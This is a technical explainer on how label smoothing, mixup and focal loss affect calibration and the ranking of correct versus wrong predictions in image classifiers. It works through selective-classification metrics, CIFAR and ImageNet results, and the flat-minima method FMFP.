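# How label smoothing, mixup and focal loss affect the ranking of correct and incorrect predictions

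## Calibration, confidence ranking and the measures of error detection

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes, and it usually gives a confidence score with each prediction. People may read that score as a probability. This requires calibration, which means that the stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right, so that about 80% of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. People may also use the score to sort predictions, keeping those with high confidence and passing the others to a doctor, a driver or a slower system. This requires a good confidence ranking, in which correct predictions have higher confidence than wrong ones.

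Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss are common training methods that affect both calibration and confidence ranking. Label smoothing trains the network on labels mixed with a uniform distribution over the classes. Mixup trains it on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the true class grows. All three often improve accuracy or calibration, but experiments show that they can also worsen the confidence ranking. The harm is large for label smoothing, uneven for mixup and slight for focal loss.

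A training method can improve calibration, bringing confidence closer to the true frequency of being right, and still worsen ranking, so that discarding the least confident predictions removes fewer errors than before. This is possible because a score can have good calibration without good ranking, and vice versa.

### From logits to the risk-coverage curve

For each input, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ unnormalised scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

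$$\sigma_k(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0, for instance, into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Other confidence scores include the max logit, the difference between the two largest logits, and the negative entropy of the softmax output. MSP is the usual default, and *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) treats it as the natural baseline for the others.

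Selective classification accepts a prediction if its confidence is at least a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage, and if the confidence score is useful, it lowers selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible $\tau$. At full coverage, selective risk equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

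The curve shows what share of inputs a classifier must reject to keep its error rate within a given limit. Cattelan and Silva plot the curves of several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. To reach a 2% error rate on the images it accepts, one large vision transformer has to reject about 38% of the images, and a smaller one about 64%. Part of that difference comes from accuracy and part from ranking, but the curve alone does not show how much each contributes.

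Error detection concerns only ranking, meaning how well the score separates a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. It is also called failure prediction or misclassification detection.

### Ten predictions, two of them wrong

Calibration has an exact definition. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $t$, the predictions with confidence $t$ are right with probability $t$. No finite test set can check every level, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

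$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|I_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(I_b) - \text{mean confidence}(I_b)\,\bigr|,$$

where $I_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number. Each bin enters the sum only through its averages.

The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

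Suppose a network makes ten predictions, eight correct and two wrong, and gives each a confidence of 0.8. All ten fall into one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.8, so ECE is 0 and calibration is perfect. But the confidence scores don't distinguish the wrong predictions from the correct ones. All sixteen pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction are tied, so AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either accepts or rejects all ten predictions.

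A different network makes the same ten predictions with a confidence of 0.99 for the eight correct ones and 0.90 for the two wrong ones. These confidences are poorly calibrated, since predictions at 0.90 should be right nine times in ten and here both are wrong. With the two groups in separate bins, ECE is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.188$ (a single bin for all ten would give 0.172). But every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.95 accepts only the eight correct predictions, which gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of zero.

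Suppose a change in the training method turned the 0.99/0.90 network into the one that gives 0.8 throughout. ECE would fall to zero, but confidence would no longer help anyone catch errors, because it would be the same for correct and wrong predictions. Real training methods move confidence far less, but they can also pull the confidence of correct predictions down towards that of wrong ones.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, distinguish calibration, which concerns absolute probabilities averaged over the inputs, from ranking, which concerns the order of single predictions relative to one another. A method that lowers a network's confidence in all its predictions may therefore correct average confidence that was too high without making it easier to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

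### One number for the whole curve

AUROC ignores how many errors a classifier makes. That is an advantage for someone studying the score alone, and a drawback for someone choosing a system to deploy. The most common summary that includes accuracy is the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, where lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the formula for a test set. Put the $n$ predictions in order from most to least confident, and let $\ell_j$ be 1 if the prediction in place $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

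$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \ell_j.$$

The inner part is the selective risk when the system accepts the $i$ most confident predictions, and the outer sum averages it over all values of $i$. AURC is therefore the expected error rate among the accepted predictions at a randomly chosen coverage.

If the two errors among the ten predictions are ranked last, selective risk is zero at the first eight ranks, 1/9 at the ninth and 2/10 at the tenth. The AURC is the average of these ten values, 0.031, which is the lowest possible for any order of these predictions. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, here 0.2.

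The best attainable AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy, and is above zero if the classifier makes any errors. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier with an error rate of 0.29, for which even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.048. A classifier with an error rate of 0.05 and a random ranking has almost the same AURC, so the raw value alone does not show how good a ranking is. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking for the same classifier and call the remainder the excess AURC, or E-AURC.

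Subtraction does not remove the influence of accuracy altogether, since a classifier with more errors also has more room for excess. Cattelan and Silva divide by that room:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{R - \text{AURC}^*},$$

where $\text{AURC}^*$ belongs to the perfect ranking and $R$ is the error rate. A perfect ranking now scores 0 and a random one 1 for every classifier. Values above 1 are possible, and they mean that the score does worse than chance.

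The perfect ranking in these formulas comes from an oracle that already knows which predictions are wrong. When the true label is uncertain, for example because two experts would label the same scan differently, no score computed from the input can match this oracle. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap between a real classifier and the oracle by a sum of five terms: label noise, the classifier's limits, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a remainder for imperfect optimisation and data shift. Only the ranking term measures what a classifier loses by accepting the wrong set of predictions at a given coverage. They also warn that mixup and focal loss change accuracy and ranking together, which makes it hard to assign a change in E-AURC to one cause. A comparison of training methods should therefore report accuracy and AUROC alongside any AURC-family metric.

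Accuracy is no substitute for a measure of ranking, because the methods that predict best do not always rank their predictions best. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compared sixteen confidence scores for detectors of malicious Android apps over thirty months of data. They tested four monthly budgets for labelling new apps. At every budget, the method with the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was not the one with the lowest E-AURC, indicating the best ranking. Their data drift over time as malware changes, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to ordinary image classification.

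### How much a confident error counts

AURC weights errors near the top of the confidence ranking more heavily than AUROC does. If two of ten predictions are wrong and they rank first and last, selective risk starts at 1, falls to 1/2, then 1/3, and so on down to 1/9, and ends at 2/10. The average is 0.30, well above the 0.2 expected from a random order. AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance, because the first error outranks all eight correct predictions and the last outranks none.

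| Order of the ten predictions | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | NAURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors last | 1 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Random order (expected) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One error first, one last | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.61 | 0.10 |

The reason is that an error in first place stays among the accepted predictions at every coverage, and at low coverage it has very few correct predictions to dilute it. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, make this exact by rewriting AURC as an error rate with weights. In a test set of $n$ predictions, the error in place $i$ from the top has the weight

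$$\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The weights average to one, so a random order has an expected AURC equal to the error rate. For ten predictions, the weights range from 2.93 for the most confident to 0.1 for the least confident. Moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.1, and moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by 0.011. In a large population, the weight becomes $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with lower or equal confidence, and grows without limit as $G$ approaches one. With 10,000 test images, an error in first place has about fourteen times the weight of an error in the middle of the ranking.

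Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They argue that a measure covering all thresholds should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed, which AURC does not guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, they compare two confidence scores from different training set-ups. One had both higher accuracy and better AUROC, but AURC favoured the other because of a few very confident errors out of 446 in total. Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore magnify mistakes in the test labels, which no confidence score could predict.

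Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. Selective risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions. Generalised risk divides it by the number of all predictions, so it is the share of cases in which the system both accepts a prediction and gets it wrong. Averaged over coverage, it has a simple relation to AUROC and to the accuracy $a$:

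$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.02 with both errors last and 0.10 with one error first and one last. A random order also gives 0.10, in agreement with AUROC. (The formula describes a large population; averaging directly over the ten thresholds adds 0.01 to each value.) Moving an error one place up or down now changes the value by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, and the most confident error adds about twice as much as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues ranked thirteen confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of the six the top three changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC.

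Whether AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is a defect depends on the use. An operator who can tolerate only one error in a hundred will work at low coverage, where a handful of confident errors determines whether that target is reachable. A measure that gives them little weight would mislead that operator. Traub and colleagues still use selective risk to judge a system at a fixed threshold, and object only to averaging it over all thresholds. The strongest evidence that a training method harms the ranking is that both AURC and AUROC worsen. If only AURC worsens, the cause may be a few images at the top of the confidence ranking, and researchers should inspect those images before attributing the change to the training method.

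### Chow's rule and the limits of rescaling

C. K. Chow's 1970 work on rejection gives a reason to expect MSP to rank predictions well. Suppose that a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of $c$. If the predicted class is the true one with probability $p$, accepting the prediction has an expected loss of $1-p$. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to predict the most probable class and accept when $1-p$ is below $c$. With $c = 0.2$, the system should accept whenever $p$ exceeds 0.8. This rule makes MSP the optimal score, provided that the softmax output equals the true class probabilities given the input.

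Franc and colleagues extend the result to settings without an explicit cost of rejection. A hospital might set a tolerable error rate and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize the error rate. Both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's: accept the predictions with the smallest probability of error. This works for fixed coverage because, if the system had accepted a riskier prediction and rejected a safer one, swapping them would lower the selective risk without changing coverage.

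Optimal rejection does not require the full strength of Chow's condition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where once the probability of a class is known to exceed 0.8, it does not matter whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. More generally, Franc and colleagues state that a score is sufficient if it orders inputs as their true probability of error does, whatever its numerical values. Xia and colleagues give the extreme example of raising the true probability of the predicted class to the power of 1,000. A prediction that is right 99% of the time then has a confidence of about 0.00004, which is absurd as a probability but still optimal as a basis for rejection because the order of the predictions is unchanged.

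The same reasoning limits what calibration after training can do. Applying a strictly increasing function to every confidence score preserves their order. The system therefore accepts the same predictions at any given coverage, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, so selective risk, AURC and AUROC stay the same and only ECE can change. For the network with confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, a function that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 lowers ECE from 0.188 to zero and leaves AUROC at 1. For the network that gives 0.8 to everything, no function of the score can improve the ranking, because equal inputs give equal outputs. Poor calibration is thus easy to repair with some held-out data when the ranking is good, but a poor ranking can't be repaired this way.

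The argument holds only if the function is strictly increasing and acts on the confidence score alone. Some calibration methods are not strictly increasing. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within a bin the same value, which erases the order inside the bin. Temperature scaling does not act on the confidence score alone, because it divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. It can slightly reorder predictions by MSP, since predictions with the same MSP may differ in how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

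Chow's rule explains why MSP is a sensible default after ordinary training. Cross-entropy on unaltered labels is lowest when a network's outputs match the true class probabilities, and a network that came close to them would also rank its predictions almost optimally. Label smoothing and mixup change the labels and focal loss changes the loss, so training no longer pushes the softmax output directly toward those probabilities. The ranking can still be just as good if the resulting confidence is an increasing function of the confidence under the true probabilities. It gets worse when the training method shifts the confidence of two predictions by different amounts and places the incorrect one above the correct one. Correcting the order requires information that MSP doesn't use, such as the other logits, the network's internal features or the outputs of other models.

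## A comparison of calibration methods on CIFAR and ImageNet

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that label smoothing, mixup and focal loss mostly made error detection worse. By 2022, when the group presented these results at the European Conference on Computer Vision, all three methods had a reputation for improving calibration, which could reasonably have been expected to make errors easier to catch. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the study with new training runs, which serve as a check on the first results.

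### Five training methods on six networks

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network (ResNet110), a WideResNet, a DenseNet and a ConvMixer on both datasets, and added two compact networks, MobileNet-v2 and EfficientNet, in a supplement. They trained every network for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and held out 10% of the training images for validation. They repeated each experiment three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. They used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the measure of confidence throughout.

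They took the strength of each method from earlier work on calibration:

- Label smoothing moves 0.05 of the label's weight from the true class to the other classes. With ten classes, this is the same as mixing the label with a uniform distribution at $\alpha \approx 0.056$.
- Mixup draws its mixing weight from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution. Most draws fall near 0 or 1, so most mixed images look much like one of the two originals.
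- Focal loss uses $\gamma = 3$, which multiplies the loss by $(1-p)^3$ when the true class has probability $p$. An image at $p = 0.9$ keeps a thousandth of its ordinary loss.
- CS-KD (class-wise self-knowledge distillation) penalises a network for giving different outputs to two images of the same class.
- The L1 penalty adds 0.01 times the sum of the absolute logits to the loss.

Mixup and focal loss both improved calibration on CIFAR-10. Mixup lowered the ECE of ResNet110 from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. For DenseNet, mixup lowered the ECE from 2.96% to 1.39%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.36%.

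Error detection got worse. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for ResNet110. AUROC and the false-positive rate are in percent, and AURC and E-AURC are multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, as explained below.

| Data and training | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate | Error rate (arithmetic) | NAURC (arithmetic) |
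|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 90.76 | 9.94 | 7.94 | 45.01 | 6.3% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 81.89 | 24.50 | 22.57 | 44.76 | 6.1% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 86.93 | 15.05 | 13.31 | 41.18 | 5.8% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 90.70 | 10.70 | 8.30 | 45.85 | 6.8% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 85.00 | 93.90 | 50.88 | 66.02 | 27.9% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing | 82.85 | 111.18 | 69.46 | 63.93 | 27.5% | 0.30 |
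| CIFAR-100, mixup | 84.03 | 95.03 | 57.57 | 63.68 | 26.1% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 84.22 | 96.60 | 52.97 | 66.60 | 28.0% | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, a random correct prediction ranks above a random wrong one about 91% of the time after ordinary training (an AUROC of about 91) and about 82% of the time after label smoothing, which also makes AURC two and a half times as high. CS-KD and the L1 penalty fall between the two, with AUROCs of 85.89 and 87.19. On CIFAR-100, the L1 penalty lowers AUROC as much as label smoothing does, to 82.73.

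With only three runs, these gaps should be compared with the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, the baseline AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.60 points. Label smoothing lowers AUROC by 8.87 points, more than five times its own standard deviation of 1.64. Mixup lowers it by 3.83 points, nearly four times its standard deviation of 0.98. Focal loss lowers it by 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so there is no detectable change.

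The gaps are smaller on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing still has a clear drop of 2.15 points, against standard deviations of about 0.35. Mixup's drop of 0.97 is barely larger than its own standard deviation of 0.80, and with three runs it could easily be chance. Focal loss's drop of 0.78 is about twice the baseline's standard deviation.

The other networks show the same order of harm on CIFAR-10, with one exception:

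| AUROC on CIFAR-10 | Baseline | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 90.76 | 81.89 | 86.93 | 90.70 |
| WideResNet | 93.24 | 85.30 | 91.18 | 91.86 |
| DenseNet | 92.87 | 84.45 | 91.17 | 92.31 |
| ConvMixer | 92.02 | 86.01 | 90.25 | 91.32 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 92.29 | 88.93 | 90.86 | 91.44 |
| EfficientNet | 90.23 | 87.72 | 90.11 | 89.24 |

Label smoothing lowers the score by 2.5 to 8.9 points, and each drop is well outside the spread between runs. Mixup lowers it by 0.1 to 3.8 points. With EfficientNet, mixup causes no visible drop, and focal loss lowers the score slightly more than mixup does.

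Focal loss barely changes AUROC in several settings. The drops for ResNet110 and ConvMixer are smaller than the standard deviations, and the drop for DenseNet (0.56) is only slightly larger than the baseline's standard deviation (0.44). Other drops are clearer, but they stay below 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the drop is just over 0.8 points for WideResNet and DenseNet. The largest is 1.65 points, for MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-100, where focal loss does worse than label smoothing. Focal loss probably lowers AUROC slightly, since nearly all the differences are in that direction, although some are too small to be conclusive on their own.

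### Separating errors from their order

A higher AURC could simply mean more errors. The published figures allow a check, because AURC minus E-AURC is the AURC of a perfect ranking, and that depends only on the error rate $r$. With a perfect ranking, selective risk is zero until coverage reaches $1-r$. From there the system accepts errors, and at coverage $c$ the selective risk is $1-(1-r)/c$. The area under this last stretch is

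$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

For the ResNet110 baseline on CIFAR-10, the difference is 9.94 − 7.94 = 2.00, or 0.0020 without the multiplier. Solving for $r$ gives an error rate of about 6.3%. The method also works on the later runs, for which Zhu and colleagues also reported accuracy. It gives error rates of 5.7%, 5.3% and 6.1% for the baseline, mixup and label smoothing, which match the reported accuracies of 94.30%, 94.69% and 93.86%.

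Label smoothing left the error rate of ResNet110 almost unchanged, at 6.1% compared with 6.3% without it. The rise in AURC from 9.94 to 24.50 therefore comes entirely from worse ranking. NAURC rose from 0.13 to 0.38.

Mixup reduces errors relative to the baseline but ranks correct and incorrect predictions less well. On CIFAR-100 the two effects nearly cancel in AURC, which goes from 93.90 to 95.03, while E-AURC rises from 50.88 to 57.57. AURC alone therefore hides the worse ranking. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, AURC improves slightly with mixup (51.97 to 50.54) although E-AURC gets worse (30.18 to 32.00). ConvMixer on CIFAR-100 is an exception, since its E-AURC falls from 41.20 to 39.38 with mixup, though the standard deviation of 2.65 is larger than the gain.

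With focal loss on CIFAR-10, the small rise in AURC seems to come from extra errors, since the error rate goes from 6.3% to 6.8% while NAURC stays at 0.13. The comparison supports the claim that label smoothing harms the ranking in every setting and that mixup harms it in most. It only weakly supports the same claim for focal loss.

### The false-positive rate and the most confident predictions

The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate seems to contradict the other columns of the first table. It is the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing hardly changes it (45.01% to 44.76%) and mixup lowers it to 41.18%, while AUROC falls for both.

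This measure uses a single threshold near the bottom of the confidence ranking. Only the least confident 5% of correct predictions fall below it, along with more than half of the errors. The measure does not depend on the order of predictions above the threshold, so an error there counts the same whether it ranks just above the threshold or first.

AUROC does depend on that order. Let $F(t)$ be the share of errors that the system accepts when it accepts a share $t$ of the correct predictions. Then

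$$1-\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 F(t)\,dt,$$

and the false-positive rate in the table is the single value $F(0.95)$. Since $F$ never decreases and cannot exceed 1, the stretch from $t = 0.95$ to $t = 1$ adds between $0.05 \times F(0.95)$ and 0.05 to the integral. That is between 0.022 and 0.050 for both the baseline and label smoothing. But the whole integral grows from 0.092 to 0.181, an increase of 0.089. The bottom stretch can account for at most 0.028 of this, so at least two thirds of the damage must lie among the predictions above the threshold.

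E-AURC also gives some indication of where the ranking gets worse, because AURC weights errors near the top most heavily. Label smoothing roughly doubles $1-\text{AUROC}$ but nearly triples E-AURC, so some errors have evidently moved close to the top of the ranking. Mixup has a similar but smaller effect, increasing $1-\text{AUROC}$ by 41% and E-AURC by 68%.

The effect on a user depends on how many predictions the system rejects. At the 95% threshold, all three versions of ResNet110 accept about 92% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Combining the published false-positive rates with the calculated error rates gives a selective risk of about 3.1% for the baseline, 3.0% for label smoothing and 2.6% for mixup. At this coverage, label smoothing does no harm and mixup may help, although the standard deviations of the false-positive rates, about 2.5 points each, are too large to be sure of the gain.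 A user who needs a very low error rate has to reject far more images, and so relies on the ranking among confident predictions, which label smoothing and mixup make worse.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their risk-coverage curves for ResNet110 that the baseline has the lowest risk. This can apply only at lower coverage, because at full coverage mixup has a lower error rate and therefore lower risk.

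### ImageNet and the second set of runs

CIFAR images are small, and both datasets have few classes by modern standards, so Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the effect carries over to ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on its 1.2 million training images, reaching accuracies of 70.20% and 76.14%. The calibration methods again gave worse error detection than the baseline on both networks. Zhu and colleagues published these results only as charts, so the charts support the direction of the effect but not a comparison of its size with CIFAR. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the baseline also had the highest AUROC with both networks.

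The 2024 runs, which used three of the original networks and cut the learning rate at different epochs, reproduce the main pattern. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC is 90.13 for the baseline, 86.21 for mixup and 81.41 for label smoothing. Focal loss reaches 90.66 and is now slightly ahead of the baseline, another sign that its effect in this setting is too small to measure with three runs. On CIFAR-100, AUROC is 84.91 for the baseline, 84.60 for mixup, 82.40 for label smoothing and 84.63 for focal loss. Mixup's drop is 0.31 points, compared with 0.97 in the original runs. Label smoothing is the only one of the three methods with a clear effect on ResNet110 on both datasets and in both sets of runs.

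The same group ran both sets of experiments with closely related settings, so their agreement is weak evidence that other laboratories would get the same results. The controlled experiments of Xia and colleagues, discussed in the next section, provide independent evidence on label smoothing. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix, a mixing method that pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. CutMix raised accuracy slightly and worsened AURC. This resembles the mixup results, but CutMix is a different method, so the experiment does not replicate them.

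Zhu and colleagues also tested methods for detecting inputs from classes that the network has never seen, but these did not help to find ordinary errors either. Using the max logit instead of MSP lowered the AUROC of the ResNet110 baseline on CIFAR-10 from 90.13 to 85.00. LogitNorm, which rescales the logits to a constant length during training, lowered it to 88.82, and on CIFAR-100 from 84.91 to 79.56. (Logit normalisation after training is a different procedure and does not change the network.) A method can therefore improve the detection of unseen classes and still make ordinary errors harder to detect, even though both tasks involve rejecting doubtful inputs.

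### Does lower confidence explain the harm?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of separation between correct and wrong predictions. In their account, label smoothing, mixup, focal loss and the other penalties improve calibration by lowering confidence on all samples, which erases information about which samples are hard.

They support the account with three observations on ResNet110 and CIFAR-10. The confidence histograms for correct and wrong predictions overlap more after label smoothing than after ordinary training. The average confidence of correct predictions is lower during training with the calibration methods. Mixup and label smoothing improve ECE over the whole test set but worsen it on the correct predictions alone, which they interpret as underconfidence.

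The last observation adds no information to the one before it. Accuracy among correct predictions is 1 in every bin, so their ECE is 1 minus their average confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated network would have a positive ECE on this subset unless it were certain of every correct prediction. A rise in this ECE therefore shows that confidence has fallen, but not whether the ranking of correct and incorrect predictions has changed.

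A general fall in confidence cannot explain the harm by itself. Multiplying every score by 0.9 would move the histograms down and closer together but leave the order unchanged. The order changes only if some correct predictions lose more confidence than wrong ones, such as when a correct prediction falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and a wrong one falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

Temperature scaling lowers an overconfident network's confidence without retraining, so it offers a rough test of whether label smoothing harms error detection through a general reduction in confidence. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling did not improve error detection, and the 2024 version reports results for three networks on both datasets. With the temperature fitted on validation data, AUROC falls by 0.2 to 1.8 points; for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it falls from 90.76 to 89.15. With the temperature fitted on the test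 set, which no real user could do, AUROC rises by at most 0.24 points. These changes are much smaller than the 8.87-point drop that label smoothing causes for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, so most of label smoothing's harm must come from something other than a general reduction in confidence.

In the longer version, Zhu and colleagues restate their account with a decomposition from the theory of proper scoring rules, which are losses that reward a forecaster for stating the true probabilities. Let $S$ be the network's vector of softmax probabilities for an input and $Q$ the vector of true class probabilities. Let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same $S$. If $d$ is the divergence that belongs to the scoring rule, then

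$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Q)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping loss}}.$$

Calibration loss is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Grouping loss is positive when the network gives the same output to inputs with different true probabilities. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally common kinds of input, and is right 99% of the time on one and 61% on the other. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time overall. But its accuracy on each kind differs from its confidence by 0.19, which gives a grouping loss of $0.19^2 \approx 0.036$ under squared error.

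Zhu and colleagues estimated the density of predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and compared it with the baseline's, as evidence that label smoothing raises the grouping loss. The choice of 0.95 weakens the comparison because it is the training target for the true class under their label smoothing settings, so many predictions would gather there even if their order stayed perfect. Density also doesn't measure how much the true probabilities differ within the group. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that the ranking has become worse.

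The separability account therefore describes the outcome well, but it does not explain why confidence falls by unequal amounts. Xia and colleagues later explained this for label smoothing by analysing its gradients. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that better calibration must harm error detection, and they offer a training method that improves both.

### Training for flat minima

The idea came partly from the way AUROC changes during training. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy keeps rising until the end of training, but AUROC peaks earlier and then declines. Zhu and colleagues call this "reliable overfitting". Stopping early would preserve the ranking but lower accuracy, so they looked for a way to keep both.

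A trained network sits near a minimum of its training loss, and the minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. At a flat minimum, such changes rarely turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The researchers reasoned that this requires a wide margin between the probability of the true class and those of the other classes, and conjectured that flat minima have a larger confidence gap between correct and wrong predictions.

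Their method, Flat Minima for Failure Prediction (FMFP), combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights $\theta$ whose loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low even after the worst small change:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon), \qquad \hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|}.$$

The expression for $\hat\epsilon$ approximates the worst change of size $\rho$ to the weights. At each step, SAM calculates the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, calculates a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The second gradient calculation roughly doubles the computation per update.

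Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps a running average of the weights from the later part of training. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of $n$ saved versions, adding a new version $\theta$ changes the average to $(n\bar\theta+\theta)/(n+1)$. On CIFAR, FMFP starts from an ordinary network at epoch 120 and trains it further with SAM while averaging the weights. The final network is a single set of weights, so prediction takes no more compute than with the ordinary network.

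In the 2022 runs, FMFP raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.76 to 93.76, and lowered AURC from 9.94 to 5.57 and ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 85.00 to 87.24 and ECE fell from 15.71% to 3.41%. These AUROC gains are large compared with the standard deviations, which for FMFP are about 0.1.

In the 2024 runs of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, FMFP raised AUROC from the baseline's 90.13 to 94.07 and lowered ECE from 3.83% to 0.45%. Accuracy rose only from 94.30% to 94.36%, so it is not the main cause of the better ranking. Because calibration and ranking improved together, this result is a counterexample to any general trade-off between them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 73.30% to 75.60%, so part of the gain in AURC there comes from fewer errors.

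The size of FMFP's improvement varies by model and metric. On Tiny-ImageNet, FMFP halved ResNet-18's ECE from 10.13% to 4.79% but raised its AUROC only from 86.49 to 86.86. ResNet-50's AUROC rose more, from 86.22 to 87.71. The group did not test FMFP on the full ImageNet. FMFP combines SAM and SWA, but for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 runs, each technique alone reached almost the same AUROC as both together (93.73 for SAM and 93.69 for SWA). Combining them made more difference to ECE, which was 1.86% with SAM alone and 1.33% with SWA alone.

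The reason the method works is less certain. The margin argument concerns correct predictions, and flatness could just as well stabilise wrong ones and keep their confidence high. In the group's histograms, however, the confidence of errors falls while that of correct predictions stays high. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models at flat minima rely less on misleading features, which would leave errors near the boundary between classes. They also cite a theoretical bound in which a flatter minimum limits the gap between training loss and expected loss, but this bound applies to the loss as a whole, not the ranking specifically.

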